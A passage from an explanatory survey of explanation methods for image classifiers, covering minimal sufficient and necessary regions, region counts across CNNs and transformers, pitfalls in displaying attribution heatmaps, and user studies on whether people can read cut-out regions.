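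Hiding one patch at a time also does not distinguish classifier 2 from classifier 3. In both, only hiding C changes the output, so both maps mark only C, even though classifier 2 also needs A or B.

A single minimal sufficient region, by contrast, leaves out any other regions that would also be sufficient. The region {C} is correct and minimal for classifiers 1 and 3, and the cut-out looks the same for both. It does not show that classifier 1 would also output 1 for A and B together. A different search might return {A, B} for classifier 1, and the explanation would then omit C, the patch with by far the highest Shapley value.

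The cut-out also makes unequal patches look alike. For classifier 2, a search returns either {A, C} or {B, C}. Nothing can replace C, whereas A and B can replace each other, but the cut-out doesn't show this difference. Shitole and colleagues found a real example of uneven evidence in a seashore photograph that VGGNet classified as "shopping cart". A fence on the shore looked like a cart, and the network also used the fence's reflection. Its confidence was over 83% with both visible and 52% with the fence alone. The reflection was not enough by itself. A plain cut-out of the fence and its reflection would not show which mattered more.

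For the three invented classifiers, two extra runs settle most of the uncertainty. One shows only C and the other hides only C, and each classifier has a different pair of results in the table. A user can run the same two tests on any patch or region that an explanation marks as important, and they take very little computation.

### From sufficient regions to necessary ones

For any monotone classifier that outputs 1 or 0, the complete list of minimal sufficient regions determines the output for every mask. Classifier 1, for example, outputs 1 whenever C is visible or A and B both are, so the list {C}, {A, B} gives its output for all 16 masks. Shitole and colleagues describe such a list as a logical formula, an "or" of several "ands".

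The necessary regions can also be derived from the list. Hiding a set of patches changes a monotone classifier's output only if no sufficient region remains fully visible, so the set must include at least one patch from every region on the list. For classifier 1, it must include C to cover part of {C}, and either A or B to cover part of {A, B}. The minimal necessary regions are therefore {A, C} and {B, C}. Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets because each one overlaps every region on the list, and removing any patch from it would leave at least one region with no overlap.

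The relation also works in the other direction, and *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved both directions for sufficient regions with a full guarantee. A feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal necessary set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. D is on neither list, so either list alone shows that it is irrelevant.

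If a region is missing from the list, the conclusions can be wrong. If a search found only {C} for classifier 1, we would wrongly conclude that hiding C changes the output. Regions are easy to miss, as an example from Ignatiev and colleagues inadvertently shows. They use a small textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "skips" for long texts and for short texts in an old thread by an unknown author, and "reads" for all others. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, they give "short" and "new thread" as the only minimal sufficient set. But "short" and "known author" are also sufficient, because the tree predicts "reads" for any short text by a known author. The tree has the same structure as classifier 2, with "short" in the place of C.

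An image can have too many minimal sufficient regions to list. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that an image with $n$ units has at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$ of them, and that some classifiers reach this limit. Their example is a classifier that checks whether at least half the image, rounded down, is green. If all 49 patches of an image are green, any 24 of them form a minimal sufficient region, which makes about 63 trillion regions. A Shapley map of the same image is a uniform colour because every patch gets 1/49. Neither the map nor any single region would lead a reader to the classifier's simple rule.

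Real image classifiers need not be monotone, as the ladybug photograph from Kelly and Chockler showed. For a non-monotone classifier, even a complete list of minimal sufficient regions does not determine the output for every mask.

### How many regions real photographs have

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a photograph has more than one sufficient region. Shitole and colleagues looked for these regions with beam search, which explores many combinations at once but keeps only the most promising. The widest version of their search, on a 7 by 7 grid with VGGNet and the 90% confidence rule, worked as follows.

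1. A heatmap ranks the 49 patches, and the 15 highest become 15 one-patch regions.
2. The program extends each region in 15 ways, by adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches it does not yet contain.
3. The classifier runs on all 225 results, and the program keeps the 15 with the highest confidence.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the regions reach the required confidence.

This took about 28 seconds per photograph. The earlier 80% figure for regions of at most a fifth of the image comes from this kind of search. The remaining photographs needed between 11 and all 49 patches. Adding patches in the order given by a Grad-CAM map or the team's own I-GOS heatmap produced a region of ten patches or fewer for only about half of the photographs, partly because a heatmap provides a single order, while the search can drop a highly ranked patch that adds nothing to the ones already chosen.

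The team reports an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per photograph, with two as the most common number. This conflicts with their breakdown, in which 79% of photographs have only one region. If regions may share a single patch, the average rises to 4.51. All these counts are probably too low, since a search guided by a heatmap can miss regions made of low-ranked patches, and the wider searches did find more.

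Chockler and colleagues provide clearer counts with MULTEX, a tool that builds on ReX. MULTEX places small circular windows at random over ReX's responsibility map. It enlarges each window, moving it if necessary, until the visible pixels are sufficient, and then trims the excess. Finally, it selects regions that do not overlap. They ran MULTEX and the beam search on the same 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, both times requiring 90% of the original confidence. The beam search found more than one region in 30% of the photographs, and MULTEX did so in 48%.

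When MULTEX only had to preserve the top class, at any confidence, the share rose to 92%, and the most common result was three regions. So redundancy in that network is common or nearly universal, depending on how much confidence a region has to preserve.

The confidence rule can also accept regions that the model assigns to the wrong class. If a model is 30% confident in its top class, a region that keeps 27% confidence in that class passes the 90% test even if another class scores higher. Chockler and colleagues found that about 6% of the beam search's regions on ImageNet had a different top class. They treat this as a serious flaw, but at 90% it affects the counts only slightly. It became serious when they lowered the requirement to 1% of the original confidence, because almost none of the regions then had the right top class.

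ResNet50 classified one of their photographs, of a tennis player, as "racket", and MULTEX found three separate regions. Two contained part of the racket, and each gave a confidence of about 0.23. The third showed part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two would have thought the network was relying on the racket. The confidence is low in all three cases, and the plain fill around the pixels may have contributed to the result, so this is better evidence of a problem worth checking than of how the network treats shorts in ordinary photographs.

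*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) uses several regions per photograph to describe a whole class. The method matches each photograph to a similar one in which people have labelled the parts, which turns a region into a list such as "head, wing and beak". A program then picks the lists that cover the most photographs. The result is again an "or" of "ands", now for a class such as "bee-eater". The labels are correct for about 84% of the image segments. The rules do not replace the model, because the same rule might also fit other classes.

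### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a beam search on 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the hidden parts of each image. They counted the minimal sufficient regions. They also removed patches from each region one at a time and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. The table shows seven of the networks. A distilled network is trained to imitate another network, here a convolutional one.

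| Network | Regions per photograph | Patches per region | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (recent convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
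| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

These counts include overlapping regions, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if any of several small combinations of patches is enough for a confident output, and confidence drops quickly when one of those combinations is incomplete. They call it compositional if confidence builds up from many patches and falls gradually as patches are removed. Most of the convolutional networks and the distilled transformers were closer to disjunctive, and the other transformers were closer to compositional. ConvNeXt-T had many small regions, but its confidence fell gradually.

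Larger regions contain more smaller sets, which explains some of the gap in the last column, but probably not all of it. ConvNeXt-T's regions were on average only slightly larger than those of the distilled DeiT-S, yet it had more than eleven times as many smaller sets.

Retraining versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network that is common in older convolutional networks, cut the number of smaller sets by almost 80% in both. Attention was therefore not the main cause. Training also mattered, since the newer version of ResNet50 had about 60% more regions than the older one.

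Which explanation leaves out more depends on how the network combines evidence. If its confidence is close to a sum of contributions from many patches, a graded map can describe it fairly well, and the edge of a minimal region depends mostly on the chosen threshold. If the network behaves more like classifier 1, a list of regions describes it better, and a graded map merges the alternative regions.

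Region size doesn't separate transformers from convolutional networks either. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* used ReX to find one region per photograph for 15 models. The average region size ranged from about 5% of the image, for both the largest EVA transformer and one ConvNeXt model, to 25%, for an older convolutional network from the Inception family. Regions in misclassified photographs were larger by 2.6% of the image.

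The same comparison found little overlap between the regions of different models. For the best model of each of five designs, the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) was between 0.14 and 0.30. On a photograph of a seashell, most of the regions clustered around the upper part of the shell, but ResNet152's was elsewhere.

Comparing a single region per model cannot establish that the models rely on different evidence. Two models that could each classify the image from either end of the shell could still get different regions, because ReX returns only the one it ranks highest. Testing one model's region on another would help settle the question. Jiang and colleagues did a version of this with heatmaps, revealing the pixels that mattered most to one network and recording the confidence of a second. Pixels chosen for the older convolutional networks worked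 well for every group of networks, but those chosen for the ConvNeXt models worked much less well for the older networks. Some of the differences between models are therefore real, but the newer networks could often use the older networks' evidence as well as their own.

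## Why are graded maps hard to read?

A graded map is an array of numbers, but people usually see it as a coloured picture. To draw it, software must merge colour channels, handle negative values, fit the numbers to a colour scale, enlarge the array if it is coarse and often lay the result over the photograph. Each step can discard some of what the numbers meant. Even a perfect display would show only where the model's evidence was in the image, without identifying what it was.

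### Merging channels and losing signs

Gradients and integrated gradients give each pixel three values, one each for red, green and blue, but a heatmap has room for only one. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, explained networks that detect disease and damage in photographs of barley grains. They describe four ways to merge the three values $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$:

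$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i R_i \qquad \max_i R_i \qquad \max_i |R_i| \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i R_i^2}$$

Suppose a pixel has values of +0.5 for red, −0.4 for green and −0.1 for blue. The mean is 0, so the pixel looks the same as one the model ignores. The maximum and the largest magnitude are both 0.5, and the last formula gives 0.37. Reversing all three signs would not change the results of the last two formulas, because they discard the sign. Only the mean, multiplied by three, preserves the total that completeness guarantees.

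Software can also lose the sign after merging. If it plots magnitudes, evidence for the class looks the same as evidence against it. In the retina photographs of Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, a map of magnitudes would hide the contrast between the edges of a lesion and its inside. If the software sets negative values to zero, evidence against the class looks the same as no evidence. A diverging colour scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side, avoids both problems.

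### Clipping and scaling

Software that displays an attribution map has to set which values go at the two ends of the colour scale. A simple rule is to divide every value by the highest one in the map. If one stray pixel in a 224 by 224 map has a value of 10 and all the others are between 0 and 1, this rule puts those others in the lowest tenth of the scale, and the map looks almost blank.

Clipping restores the map's contrast by treating every value above a limit as equal to the limit. If the limit is the 99th percentile, the top 1% of pixels, about 500 of them, all have the same colour, so a user can no longer tell which of them matters most.

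Scaling each map to its own maximum also prevents readers from comparing the size of effects across photographs. Suppose the two most influential patches in one photograph add 0.9 and 0.45 to some output, and the two most influential patches in another add 0.09 and 0.045. After scaling, both pairs become 1 and 0.5, even though the effects in the first photograph are ten times larger.

| Patch | Value | Scaled to its own map | Scaled to both maps |
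|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, strongest | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph 1, second | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Photograph 2, strongest | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Photograph 2, second | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When each map has its own scale, both look equally "hot", although the patches in the second photograph had a tenth of the effect. Tětková and colleagues propose using one scale for a whole set of photographs, with the 99th percentile of all the values in the set at the top. Users can then compare the photographs if all the maps come from the same method. But a weak map becomes so faint that its internal pattern is hard to see, and a map's appearance depends on which other photographs are in the set.

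A shared scale helps only if equal values mean the same thing in every photograph. Kim and colleagues argue that class activation values have no clear meaning to begin with. They describe two common scaling rules, where $f$ is the value of a cell in the feature map for the class:

$$s = \frac{\max(0, f)}{f_{\max}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s = \frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

For three cells with values of −2, 0 and 4, the max rule on the left gives 0, 0 and 1, and the min-max rule on the right gives 0, 1/3 and 1. Under the min-max rule, a cell that adds nothing to the class score is a third of the way up the colour scale, and the cell that counts against the class looks blank. Adding the same constant to every class's feature values does not affect the model's probabilities, but it changes the map only under the max rule. Adding 2, for example, changes the max values to 0, 1/3 and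 1. The min-max values stay the same, but zero still marks only the lowest cell in the photograph. Kim and colleagues say these values are hard to explain to anyone because the network itself never uses the scaled numbers.

### Enlarging a coarse grid

A Grad-CAM grid of 14 by 14 cells holds 196 values, but a heatmap covering a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176, so interpolation fills in the rest. Between neighbouring cells with values of 0.9 and 0.1, a smooth enlargement passes through 0.5, which neither cell has. Much of the gradation in such a heatmap therefore comes from the enlargement rather than from the model, and its smooth edges make it look more precise than the grid is.

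Enlarging the map also assumes that each cell describes the part of the photograph directly beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) warns that this is not guaranteed in convolutional networks or transformers, since a cell or token can also carry information from other parts of the photograph.

### Reading values from colours

People are poor at reading exact values from colours. In *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations on Human Performance and Preference* (2020), Han and Nacenta showed 25 people large heatmaps of artificial data with 100 levels and asked them to tap a place with a given value. With a good colour scale and a legend, people found the exact value about 17% of the time, with an estimated average error of 4.7 levels. With digits printed over the colours, they were right 83% to 85% of the time and took no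 longer.

An error of five levels in a hundred is small if a user only wants to know roughly which areas matter, but more serious when two areas have similar values. People found the highest or lowest point 44% of the time with colour alone and 76% with digits added, though they took more than twice as long with the digits. Han and Nacenta suggest that people forget the exact colour of one area while looking at another, and that surrounding colours distort how a colour looks. Digits could work for a grid of 196 cells, but not for a map with a separate value for every pixel.

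The choice of colours can also make people read values as too high or too low. Molina, Middel and Vázquez (2023), in *Effect of color palettes in heatmaps perception*, tested two popular scales on 85 people: Blues, which runs from near-white to dark blue, and Viridis, which runs from purple through green to yellow. People tended to underestimate values with Blues and overestimate them with Viridis. The continuous version of Viridis gave the most accurate estimates, but neither scale was better overall when people had to find a cell with a given value. Tětková and colleagues use a red-to-green scale for their signed maps, a type of scale that Molina and colleagues advise against because colour-blind people have trouble with it.

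These experiments used abstract data on a plain background, whereas software often lays an attribution map over a photograph, which mixes their colours. Suppose a map shows importance as brightness, and the software averages it equally with a black-and-white photograph. A dark part of the photograph (0.2) with a high attribution value (0.8) then has a brightness of 0.5, and so does a bright part (0.8) with a low value (0.2). Putting the map beside the photograph avoids this, but the viewer has to match locations by eye.

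*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people could tell from attribution maps which of two things mattered more to a network. The network relied much more on the content of photographs than on captions printed in them. Fifty people looked at maps from two methods, and the maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Whenever one method's map conveyed the right answer, the other's did not, so the maps themselves evidently disagreed, and the way they were displayed may not have been the main problem.

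### An experiment on heatmaps, contours and masks

Researchers have rarely isolated the effect of how a map is displayed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies, whose displays included heatmaps, blurring, clouds of pixels, outlines and boxes. About 79% of the studies compared explanation methods, but fewer than five varied how a map was drawn.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) made Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and drew each map in three ways. A heatmap gave every value its own colour, a contour plot showed five lines, each joining points of equal value, and a binary mask showed only the areas above a cut-off.

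They chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because everyone would agree about a perfect or hopeless fit. They sorted the maps by cutting each one at the midpoint between its lowest and highest values and comparing the resulting region with the object's outline. A map counted as overshooting if the region covered at least 75% of the object but no more than 25% of the region lay on the object. It counted as undershooting if the region covered no more than 25% of the object and at least 75% of the region lay on it. In a third group, both figures were between 35% and 65%.

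The 90 participants were 41 college students and 49 people recruited online, and each saw only one kind of display. In each of 60 trials, they saw a photograph with the object outlined, along with nine versions of one map. The versions differed in their cut-off or, for heatmaps, in where the colour scale ended. Participants selected all the versions they thought captured the object faithfully, and could select none. They were told to consider whether the highlighted areas covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts.

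| Display | Extra versions accepted for each 0.1 rise in intersection over union | Versions accepted (of nine) when the map overshot |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 3.90 |
| Contours | 0.85 | 4.24 |
| Binary mask | 0.44 | 2.63 |

The kind of display had no significant effect by itself, but it did affect how strongly people responded to a better fit (p = 0.0009). Acceptance rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. In one example, a map of a polar bear had two bright areas with a darker gap at the animal's waist. A participant who saw heatmaps accepted six versions, apparently overlooking the gap and the fainter areas around the bear, while one who saw masks accepted three. Heatmaps and contours did not differ significantly, though participants found contours somewhat more mentally demanding.

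People also accepted more versions of maps that overshot than of maps that undershot, with averages of 3.59 and 2.41 over the three displays (p < 0.0001 for the effect of the kind of misfit). This preference was stronger for heatmaps and contours than for masks.

Participants also favoured nearly binary maps, which have a compact bright area and few intermediate values. This may partly reflect the experiment's design, because all nine versions of such a map look much alike, so anyone who accepts one will probably accept most of the others. The counts have a similar weakness when used to compare displays. A mask with a very low cut-off covers almost the whole photograph, while a contour plot with an equally low cut-off still shows the peak inside its outer line. A higher count therefore means that participants accepted more settings, not that they judged the fit more accurately.

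Zhao and colleagues asked participants to judge how well a map fit the object, which does not test whether they understood the model. If a network identifies wolves by the snow around them, an accurate map will highlight the snow, and participants following these instructions should reject it. Participants' readiness to accept maps that extend beyond the object could also cause problems in practice, because a highlighted background may be the only visible sign that the network uses it. The experiment tested only one method, which produced coarse maps, and its participants had little or no known background in AI.

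### What users complain about

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) say in *Interactivity x Explainability* that users often want to see only the extremes of a heatmap and find the intermediate colours distracting. The three studies they cite for this were about heatmaps of eye movements, video games and lecture viewing, not explanations of models. The complaint may well apply to those explanations too, but Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that intermediate colours do little harm. When they narrowed the range of values that the colours covered, which leaves fewer intermediate shades, participants' judgements stayed much the same as long as the middle of the range did not move.

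Complaints about explanations of models tend to be about problems other than grading. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and showed them four kinds of mock explanation. Heatmaps got the most mixed reviews. Some users found them intuitive, a few strongly disliked them, and another disliked the format because it felt like something for the weather. Ten of the 20 criticised heatmaps as too coarse and uninformative, often remarking, "It's just highlighting the bird". These users would have preferred a few specific features, like the ones birdwatchers use.

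One user did find a heatmap's lack of detail informative. The app had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, and the map did not highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes the two. But the researchers had drawn the maps themselves, so these reactions are evidence about the heatmap format, not about what maps of the app's real model would show.

Some people also need help reading a heatmap. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used one to explain a model that predicts which parts of a phone screen look tappable. Four participants found the heatmap confusing or wanted better instructions, and two said it was useful. Some participants wanted to know why certain elements affected the prediction more than others.

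### Where, but not what

A barley grain with pink fusarium, a fungal infection, often looks pinkish all over. If a heatmap highlights the whole grain, the network may have used its colour, its texture or its outline. These are all in the same place, so the map looks the same in each case. Merging the colour channels also removes the separate red, green and blue values, which might have given some evidence that the network used colour.

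Several Merlin users noticed that highlighting a region does not explain why it matters. One said, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people named the features they thought a network was using. Those who saw attribution maps mentioned legs, tails, bellies and outlines much more often than those who did not, and colour and background less often. According to the study, maps may lead people to focus on whatever is highlighted and give too little weight to other features that matter. A property such as overall colour is easy to miss because it has no location of its own.

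Some features are relations between parts, which are even harder to show by highlighting. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) asked people which features of artificial animals built from blocks mattered to a network. One feature was the position of the legs. One participant expected that, if this feature mattered, the highlight would cover only the legs and the nearest blocks of the spine. Thirty-eight participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. The definition of an attribution value doesn't guarantee this. If the network can determine the position of the legs from one leg, a correct map may highlight only that leg.

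Labels help with part of the problem. Panigrahi and colleagues gave 24 people explanations in which pointing at a highlighted area displayed the name of the bird part there. Participants found it significantly easier to connect these explanations to parts of the photograph. But a user who sees the label "wing" still cannot tell whether the network relied on the wing's colour, shape or markings. To find out, someone would have to change one property, keep the others fixed and run the model again. A cut-out of a sufficient region has the same limitation, because it preserves the colour, shape and texture of its pixels together.

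### The case for keeping the gradient

Replacing the colours of a graded map with a simple outline around the important part requires a cut-off, and researchers choose it in different ways. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues located objects with class activation maps by keeping everything above 20% of the highest value. Zhao and colleagues used the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, and mention earlier work that used the mean plus one standard deviation.

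Suppose ten patches have values of 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.

| Rule | Cut-off | Patches kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the highest value | 0.2 | 5 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 3 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.62 | 1 |

Each rule for choosing which patches to keep produces an equally sharp outline, so the user can't tell from the outline that another rule would have kept five times as many patches, or a fifth as many. A graded map shows that one patch stands out, two more are much weaker and the next two are weaker still. The user can then judge how much the selection depends on the cutoff.

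The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that no single cut-off suits every map. With masks and contours, participants preferred higher cut-offs for maps that extended beyond the object and lower ones for maps that covered too little of it. A fixed cut-off would therefore make some maps look worse than others for reasons unrelated to the model.

A graded display also has hidden cut-offs. Clipping sets one at the top of the scale, and setting negative values to zero sets one at the bottom. A legend with the actual values, the limits and the scaling rule would show these choices. A legend matters even more for an outline drawn at, say, 20% of a map's maximum, because a user could mistake it for the edge of a minimal sufficient region, even though nobody has tested whether the pixels inside it are sufficient for the prediction.

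## Can people recognise what an isolated region shows?

A cut-out shows part of a photograph in its original colours, so people can read it as they would any photograph, without a colour scale or legend. If the visible part is a peacock's head, it seems obvious that the model output "peacock" because of the head.

By definition, a sufficient region only has to preserve the model's output. It doesn't have to be a head, a wheel or anything else people can name, and some searches return scattered pixels. Even a recognisable region can mislead, because a person and a model may use different features of it.

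### Regions that people cannot read

Carter, Jain and colleagues (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, 2020) applied their sufficient input subsets method to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as "ship" and "bird". For images that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, they looked for a small set of pixels that would keep the confidence that high when the dataset's average colour replaced all the others. On average, fewer than 5% of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 50, were enough.

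ImageNet photographs have too many pixels to hide one at a time, so the team used gradients to choose 100 pixels to hide at each step. Inception v3, another convolutional network, needed 9.14% of the pixels on average to stay at least 90% confident. For a pizza, these pixels mostly showed the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light they showed sky. The team calls this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people.

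Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the chosen pixels clustered along the borders, which the team took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The gradient-based search may have caused some of this clustering, because it also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 images, where the slower search had produced a different pattern.

Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly and with high confidence. When they could see only the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest, they were right 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%. Four people is a small sample, but their accuracy was far below the roughly 94% that people reach on complete images.

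### Two readings of the result

The regions may be an artefact of masking. An image that is 95% one colour is unlike anything in the training data, and there are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. A search among so many strange images may well find one that happens to produce high confidence, even if its pixels matter little when the whole photograph is visible. The networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on complete images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average, as one would expect from a search that keeps confidence as high as it can at every step.

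The other reading is that the networks do use patterns that people cannot see, in which case the explanation correctly describes an odd network. The main evidence is a retraining test. Carter and colleagues reduced every training image to the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest, trained new networks on only the reduced images, and tested them on images reduced in the same way. The table shows the results for ResNet18.

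| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete images | Complete images | 95.2% |
| Complete images | Chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Complete images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Complete images | 20.9% |

The network trained on the chosen pixels did as well as the original did on complete images, and far better than one trained on random pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77.5% for the standard version on complete photographs. The chosen pixels therefore carry information about the class, and Carter and colleagues conclude that they are real statistical patterns in the datasets.

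However, some of that information may come from the choice of pixels and not from the photograph. The first network's search kept pixels that supported its own prediction, so the second network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels were visible. Results for mixed pairs of networks suggest that this happened. ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate when trained on complete images, but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels chosen with ResNet18. Removing 95% of every image is unlikely to improve a network. More likely, the choice of pixels passed on the predictions of ResNet18, the more accurate network.

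Networks trained on complete images also did poorly on pixels selected for each other. One ResNet18 classified the pixels selected for it with 94.8% accuracy, but a second, separately trained ResNet18 reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns to rely on different ones. The same result would follow if each search had found the quirks of one network.

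Neither reading has been ruled out. The networks make confident predictions from pixels that mean nothing to people, but it is unclear how much those pixels contribute when the whole photograph is visible. The proposed remedy, hiding a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing, made the sufficient regions larger and raised ResNet18's accuracy on artificially corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. It may have disrupted the hidden patterns, as the team suggests, or it may have made images with missing pixels more like those the network was trained on.

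The team also found smaller regions for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, and suggested that relying on such patterns causes real errors. ReX, which only has to preserve the top class, found larger regions for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones on other networks, so a small region is not yet a reliable sign of misclassification.

### Naming objects from cut-outs

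Many explanation methods produce more compact regions than these, and people can usually name what the compact regions show. For a pilot study in *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) photographed seven everyday objects and made two kinds of cut-out. One kind showed the regions that volunteers marked as most relevant to their own label for the object, and the other showed regions that LIME selected as supporting Inception v3's label. Twenty researchers took part and 15 returned their questionnaires.

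They named the object from 75.64% of the cut-outs that explained a correct label and from 18.52% of those that explained a wrong one. The pilot reports only significant results, and the difference between these two rates is not among them. The rates also do not compare people with LIME. A cut-out that explains a wrong label shows evidence for something else, so it is unsurprising that people had trouble naming the real object.

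Participants trusted the classifier more when they saw the volunteers' cut-outs than when they saw LIME's, with average ratings of 3.83 and 2.99. The abstract reports 79% higher trust, but these averages give 28%. The 79% matches the difference between correct and wrong labels.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a photograph people need to see to recognise the object in it. Their website started with an almost black image and revealed pixels in order of relevance, in 15 steps over a minute. Players knew that the object belonged to one of 17 classes and could type as many guesses as they liked. Seventy-six people registered and completed 3,836 rounds on 102 photographs.

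The order came from one of four sources. Occlusion ranks the parts of a photograph by hiding one square at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. ProtoPNet is a network that explains its outputs with prototypes. ClickMe is an online game in which people marked the parts they found informative.

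| Source of the order | Objects named | Average pixels revealed |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe (people) | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet may have led because it revealed a larger area, up to a sixth of the image. The maps had little in common. LRP's maps correlated only weakly with the ClickMe maps, and the occlusion and ProtoPNet maps often did not correlate with them at all. If people can name an object from several different regions, their success cannot show which region the model used.

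Comparisons between methods are fairer when all the cut-outs are the same size. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) matched the sizes in a study with 43 participants and 150 ImageNet photographs. Their method computes Shapley values for connected shapes in the photograph, and its cut-out showed the most important shape. The other methods' cut-outs showed their highest-valued pixels, up to the same total area. Participants saw a heatmap beside each cut-out and chose from four classes or "not sure".

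Participants correctly named the object in 91.7% of the Grad-CAM cut-outs, 89.7% of MorphoSHAP's, 85.6% of ShapBPT's and 81.6% of those from PartitionSHAP, which divides the image into rectangles. The method had a significant effect on accuracy overall (p < 0.01), but not on decision time. When participants later saw the full photograph, its label and all four heatmaps, they chose MorphoSHAP's as the clearest and most accurate in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%. So the explanation people prefer is not always the one that best helps them name the object. Participants also had no way to judge whether a heatmap accurately described the model.

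Seeing part of the photograph seems to help more than seeing a heatmap alone. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) briefly showed 176 people explanations of a model that recognises facial expressions. People identified the model's output more often from photographs with the less important areas masked than from heatmaps alone. But masking can mislead people as well as models. In a smaller study of skin lesions, one participant said the mask's uneven grey made a lesion appear to vary in colour, which is a warning sign for melanoma.

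### When people recognise a region and the model does not

Unlike these recognition tests, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) also checked whether the model could classify the cut-outs that people saw. The study blacked out all but 5% of each of 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. Eye tracking, outlines drawn by people, Grad-CAM or XRAI determined which 5% stayed visible. Grad-CAM and XRAI were applied to a ResNet-152 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. XRAI divides the photograph into segments and ranks them by their integrated gradients values.

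In each trial, participants read a label such as "desert" and then decided whether the visible part matched it. In the first experiment, with 24 people, wrong labels were often very different from the correct one, so participants could reject "lighthouse" for part of an office without identifying the part. In the second, with 24 other people, all wrong labels were similar to the correct one, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The table compares the second experiment's results with how often the network's top five classes included the correct one for the same parts.

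| Region chosen by | People correct: objects | People correct: rooms | People correct: landscapes | Network top five: objects | Network top five: rooms | Network top five: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | 96.0% | 93.8% | 87.1% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawing | 95.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 92.5% | 83.8% | 80.6% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

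The method that produced the most recognisable regions varied by photograph. Grad-CAM sometimes showed the base of a lighthouse and hid the top, but in dining rooms it tended to show the dishes on the table. XRAI often selected chair seats, table legs or dark computer screens, which are hard to recognise without their surroundings. When 32 participants rated how well each region depicted its class, their ratings followed much the same pattern.

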